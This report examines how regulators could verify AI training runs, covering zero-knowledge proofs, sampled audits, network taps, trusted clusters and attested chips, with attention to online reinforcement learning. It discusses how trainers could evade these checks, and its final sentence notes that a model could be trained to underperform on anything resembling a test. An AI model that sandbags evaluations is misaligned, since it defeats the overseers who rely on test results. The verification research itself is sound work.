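A zero-knowledge proof of one training update, which keeps the weights and the data secret, works roughly like this:

1. The trainer publishes commitments to the batch and to the weights before and after the update.
2. It writes the update as a very long list of equations, including one for every multiplication. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, it uses a table of all allowed inputs and outputs.
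3. It does the calculation and keeps the value of every variable.
4. The verifier sends random challenges. If any equation is false, the trainer has almost no chance of answering them consistently.
5. The verifier checks the answers against the commitments. The trainer masks its answers, so they reveal nothing else about the weights or the data.

A small example shows how a random challenge can replace a long calculation. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the trainer claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and checks whether

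A(Br) = Cr

Br is (17, 23), and multiplying this by A gives (63, 143). Cr is also (63, 143), so the claim passes the check. If the trainer had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the check needs several thousand times fewer multiplications than computing the product. Zero-knowledge systems run similar checks on committed values that the verifier never sees.

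Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. One reason, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), is that proof systems calculate with whole numbers of up to 256 bits, while AI chips work fastest with short, rounded numbers. The trainer also has to account for every intermediate value. In one existing system, proving a single fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though the step changes only a small set of added weights.

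In return, the verifier can check an update without the weights or its own cluster. But as with exact repetition, it does not learn why the trainer chose its reward function or filter.

### A design for proving large runs

Proving every step of a large run this way is out of reach. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that training would take about 500,000 times as much work. They propose proving only small samples of the computation, in the following order:

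1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification itself stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the trainer proves one full update on them. This shows that its machines can run the committed procedure.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step and link the hashes in a chain. Devices on the cables between machines, called network taps, hash the traffic independently.
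4. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which freezes it, and only then reveals the random seed that selects what to check.
5. For each selected step, the trainer reloads the stored weights, repeats the calculation, and proves that sampled numbers are correct and match the hashes.

A trainer who knew the seed in advance could run the selected steps honestly and invent the others. The taps guard against a trainer who uses its chips for something else and writes a consistent chain of hashes for a run that never took place.

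Earlier proof systems replace the GPU's rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one that ran. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the GPU's own arithmetic, including the rounding. They can't use the matrix check above, because rounding would make A(Br) and Cr differ even for an honest trainer. Instead, the auditor picks 4,605 entries of a result and has the trainer prove each one. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^4605, or about 1 in 10^20. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor misses the error 63 per cent of the time.

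For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and a training budget of 100 million dollars, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect deterministic software to add 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to the cost and hashing to add 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, a total of about 2 to 10 per cent. Nobody has measured this at scale. The figures for determinism come from a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, and the hashing figure assumes a better program than the simple version, which adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent. Large runs also often split single layers among several GPUs, and the existing deterministic settings for this reduce the bandwidth between those GPUs by 64 to 89 per cent. The estimate therefore depends on someone writing faster software.

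Proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about 14,000 dollars extra. The suggested mix of checks costs 326,000 dollars, or 0.33 per cent of the budget, but fully checks only ten of the 100,000 steps. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, ten random full checks would have just under a 10 per cent chance of finding one. The mix also contains thousands of smaller checks, but each covers only a small part of a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider 500 to 1,000 full checks for a trainer who might cheat anywhere, which would cost 7 to 14 million dollars.

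Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. The riskiest part is proving that backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change, was done correctly. No one has done this for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, and they say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Their first target is a model with a million weights. The model in the cost estimate has 405,000 times as many.

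### What the design lacks for reinforcement learning

The design covers the early training of "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. An appendix lists reinforcement learning as one of thirteen open problems and names five additions:

- The specification must include the random seed and sampling settings for each rollout.
- The trainer must prove that the committed policy and seed produce the stored rollouts.
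- Some algorithms keep the policy close to an older model, so the specification must identify that model.
- A fixed scoring program must be part of the specification. A reward model needs a commitment covering its own training.
- The proof must cover the rule that limits how far one update can go, because its effect on each token depends on the policy's probabilities.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a fixed program can score, which avoids the need for a separate proof for a reward model. This seems a sensible first target, but the list leaves out the problems of discarded rollouts, rollouts generated by several policies, and tools and websites that the policy uses.

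The estimate of 2 to 10 per cent does not include the extra time needed to generate rollouts deterministically, which averaged 34 per cent in the SGLang developers' tests. If generation takes 75 per cent of a run's time, this alone would lengthen the run by about 26 per cent, roughly what Jiang's software added to a complete step. An overhead below 10 per cent may be possible for online runs, but nobody has shown it yet.

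The appendix gives no cost for proving rollouts. Xia and colleagues list a system that needs 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, proving a rollout of 10,000 tokens would take over an hour, and a batch of 4,096 such rollouts would take about 186 days. Another system proves whole generated texts, but at no more than 174 tokens per minute, even for GPT-2. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, which would cut the time per rollout to about three minutes. Xia and colleagues note that this figure comes from a vendor's blog post and has not been peer reviewed. Even if it is correct, a verifier would have to accept proofs for only a sample of the rollouts.

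### Proving fine-tuning steps or a test score

Akgül and colleagues have a system that proves every step of a fine-tuning run. To save work, it trains only a small set of added weights and replaces some functions with approximations. With texts of 2,048 tokens, each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove. The system then combines the step proofs into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in less than 0.2 seconds. Xia and colleagues note that Akgül's paper does not report the size of the model, so it is unclear whether this system is faster than others.

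The system needs a dataset fixed in advance. Akgül and colleagues mention extending it to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, but the pairs would still have to exist before the run.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the training out of the proof. The auditor chooses a test and an acceptable range of scores, and the trainer commits to a checkpoint. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this commitment, so the trainer cannot prepare the model for them. The trainer then proves the checkpoint's score without showing the weights.

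The proof covers only the finished checkpoint, so the proving time does not depend on the length of the run, and the method works the same way for online reinforcement learning as for training on a fixed dataset. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They added up the times for separate operations on synthetic numbers and have not timed a complete proof for a real model. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

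The main tests measure the probability the model assigns to a given text. They can reveal some changes, as in a case Liang and colleagues cite where training on biomedical texts lowered a model's loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99. But they may miss the effects of reinforcement learning, which left no usable trace in the loss on written solutions in Dai and colleagues' experiment. To prove how well a policy solves problems, the trainer would also have to prove that the policy generated its answers, at the slow rates above. Liang and colleagues warn that a proved score does not guarantee a model's origin or safety.

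### Rewards from outside the computation

Hosted judges, human raters and live websites cause a further problem, because the trainer cannot write their behaviour as equations. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can verify in zero knowledge all computations that rely on answers from an outside source, such as a physician or a laboratory. This holds even if the verifier has much more time than the computation took.

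Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a company that claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test but wants to keep the molecule's structure secret. A verifier who asks the laboratory about the molecule has to reveal the structure. If the verifier does not ask, the company could pick a molecule at random and invent the results. Chiesa and colleagues do not discuss rewards in reinforcement learning, but a hosted judge raises a similar difficulty. To confirm a score, the verifier would have to send the judge the rollout that the trainer wants to hide.

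The result concerns a method that would have to work for all sources, including one that answers at random, so some outside rewards may still be provable. It is also irrelevant if the trainer is willing to show the verifier its rollouts. Otherwise, Chiesa and colleagues propose that the source sign each question together with its answer. A trainer could then prove that it has a valid signature for a score without revealing the rollout. The verifier would have to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers, as it would with the signed logs of a hosted judge.

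Data from websites can have a similar guarantee. A trusted program can confirm that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is correct (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). This is often enough to check a rollout, because the verifier needs to know what the agent read, whether or not it was true.

### Network taps and trusted clusters

A verifier can also record the data sent between machines and rerun some of the computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines this with a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard so that neither can tamper with the checks or steal the weights. If an audit of 60 updates out of 1,000 takes about 3 per cent of a run's computation, a trainer with 10,000 chips would need a trusted cluster of about 300 comparable chips. The cluster would also have to reproduce the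 trainer's arithmetic.

If some machines generate rollouts and others compute updates, a network tap between them could hash the new weights sent to the first group and the finished rollouts sent back. If the trainer filters rollouts only after they reach the second group, the tap would also record the ones it discards. The verifier could then compare the transcript with an independent count of rollouts, which neither a proof of the updates nor the trainer's own record provides. Neither *Verifying International Agreements on AI* nor Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe this use, but it follows from the layout of such runs.

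Network taps would not work for every run, because those of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cannot capture traffic between GPUs in the same machine. Jiang, for example, ran the whole loop on one machine with eight GPUs. A tap outside it would capture prompts going in and perhaps checkpoints coming out, but no rollouts or rewards.

A tap on the data centre's internet connection could also record web pages as they arrive. Since most sites encrypt their traffic, the trainer would have to save the encryption keys and reveal them during an audit. The trusted cluster could then replay the pages to the policy. The cluster could also run stored environments and frozen reward models itself, but not hosted judges.

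*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes using power meters and similar sensors to check that the declared work accounts for what the chips did. This is harder in online reinforcement learning because chips often wait for the longest rollouts to finish. A verifier must allow for these pauses to avoid accusing honest trainers, but a dishonest trainer could then use them to hide undeclared work.

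A verifier could add some versions of taps and sensors to existing chips, but the strongest taps need new hardware next to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that a determined state could get around both chip features and external devices until much more research is done. It describes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as closer to ready, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. People may be the best source of evidence that records are selective, since an engineer may know that a filter for "old" rollouts is really there to favour a certain behaviour.

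### Chips that report what they ran

Some chips can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where the machine's owner cannot change it. The chip can then sign a statement of which program it ran, which is called attestation. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would add a separate guarantee processor to each AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how this processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. A tamper-resistant case would protect the processor and might destroy the chip if someone tried to open the case.

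In principle, this gives the closest view of an online run. The processor could hash the policy's weights, the seed and the finished text of each rollout, even when the whole run stays inside one machine. It could also confirm that the declared scoring program ran, but only if that program runs on a monitored chip. Many fixed scoring programs and environments run on ordinary processors, which would also need protection.

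Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a few companies own the designs of such chips, and that developing new ones for verification would take six to ten years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. The two estimates may concern different levels of security. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the first versions may be improvised ones that rival states would not accept in the long run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' own proposal also needs new hardware. Their preferred tap must hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and their alternative is a commercial network card whose maker the verifier would have to trust.

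Aarne and Petrie suggest reducing the need for trust by having two rival blocs each build a guarantee processor for the same chip. The chip would lock if the processors disagreed, so exploiting a secret weakness in one would not be enough to cheat.

This approach is particularly weak for small reinforcement learning runs. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking rules on developing large models would take many compromised chips, but breaking rules on fine-tuning and other later training would take only a few. In their example, inspectors examine a random one in 1,000 finished devices in detail. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. With eight tampered devices, as many as Jiang used, the chance is 0.8 per cent. Aarne and Petrie therefore add other safeguards, such as tracking chips and distributing them to customers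 at random, so that a cheat cannot simply buy the compromised ones.

### Telling rollouts from ordinary use

A language model does the same calculation when it answers a customer and when it generates a rollout. Some patterns, such as eight answers to the same prompt, suggest training, but a trainer can spread these over many machines. The purpose can also change later. If a company saves its customers' conversations and ratings on Monday and uses them to train the model on Friday, no sensor could have detected on Monday that they would become training data.

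According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is difficult to classify workloads from power use alone when the operator is trying to deceive the verifier, and limits on bandwidth are more promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside, which could carry the text of ordinary answers but not the gradients that machines exchange in a large training run.

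The proposal targets large-scale early training and would do much less to stop online reinforcement learning. Rollouts are text, and 4,096 of them with 10,000 tokens each total only about 164 megabytes. The weight updates sent back can be similarly small, averaging 108 megabytes in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs. A trainer could also avoid the slow connection, since 128 chips are enough to run the whole loop for a model like Jiang's.

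Changes to the weights are a more reliable sign of online reinforcement learning than the way a model generates text. A model in ordinary use can keep the same weights for weeks, but in online reinforcement learning they change with every update. If attested machines may load only weights whose hashes are on an approved list, a trainer cannot use those machines to generate rollouts with a new policy without registering it. The hash has to cover any small set of added weights, because fine-tuning often changes only those. The trainer could still save customer conversations for one later update, but the check would reveal the new version when the trainer tried to use it on a monitored machine.

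A trainer that reports its rollouts as ordinary use could hide about three quarters of a run's computation, so a limit on computation for reinforcement learning has to state whether generating rollouts counts toward it.

### Claims that need no full transcript

Some rules need much less evidence than a complete transcript. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a trainer can publish a limit before the run, and each proof adds the computation of its step to a running total:

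F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t), where F(t) must not exceed F_max

The proof fails if total computation exceeds the limit, so it could support rules such as the EU AI Act's threshold of about 10^25 operations, which at present relies on what trainers report. The auditor can also use the network taps to count steps, because machines have to exchange data at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of checking a computing limit at 15,000 to 25,000 dollars. They save part of the cost by testing whether randomly chosen inputs belong to the committed dataset. If a trainer used twice as much data as it declared, seven such tests would have a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 2^−7) of finding an undeclared input. An online run has no such dataset, so the verifier would need a commitment to each batch.

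A verifier can also limit total computation by counting chip-hours. It adds up the work it can confirm and checks that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This rules out large runs more easily than small ones. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can account for 95 per cent of them, 36,000 are unexplained. Jiang's 50-step test used about 170 GPU-hours, so that would be enough for about 200 runs of that size.

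The same counting could support a limit on the amount of reinforcement learning, such as the share of training steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also mention a claim that a run contains no reinforcement learning at all. Such a claim depends heavily on the definition. Suppose a trainer gives correct rollouts a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and uses these rewards directly as advantages. The update then follows

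Σ rᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ)

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout yᵢ, p is the probability that the policy gives it, and ∇ stands for the direction in which the weights should change to increase what follows. Rollouts with a reward of 0 drop out, so the update is the same as ordinary training on the correct ones. A trainer could generate rollouts, keep the correct ones, and report each round as ordinary fine-tuning. A ban would therefore have to cover repeated training on a model's own selected outputs, and the verifier would need to know where the data came from.

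Attested hardware can help a regulator enforce rules about the code used in training, such as a requirement to run an approved scoring program or safety test, or to keep agents in an environment without internet access. The chip's signature shows only that the approved program ran on that chip, so the regulator still has to judge the program itself.

The verifier can check rules about what a model can do by testing the final model, without examining its training history. This would suit the cap on benchmark scores that Shavit suggested for models trained on code generation. The trainer could prove the test result with a proof like that of Liang and colleagues, or the verifier could run the test in a trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment handles long generated answers more easily, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current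 chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Either way, the verifier has to compare the tested model's hash with that of the model in use. Test scores cannot show whether the trainer obeyed a ban on a type of data or a training method, since different training runs can lead to the same score. A trainer could also teach a model to do badly on anything that looks like a test, and neither a correct proof nor a secure chip would reveal this.
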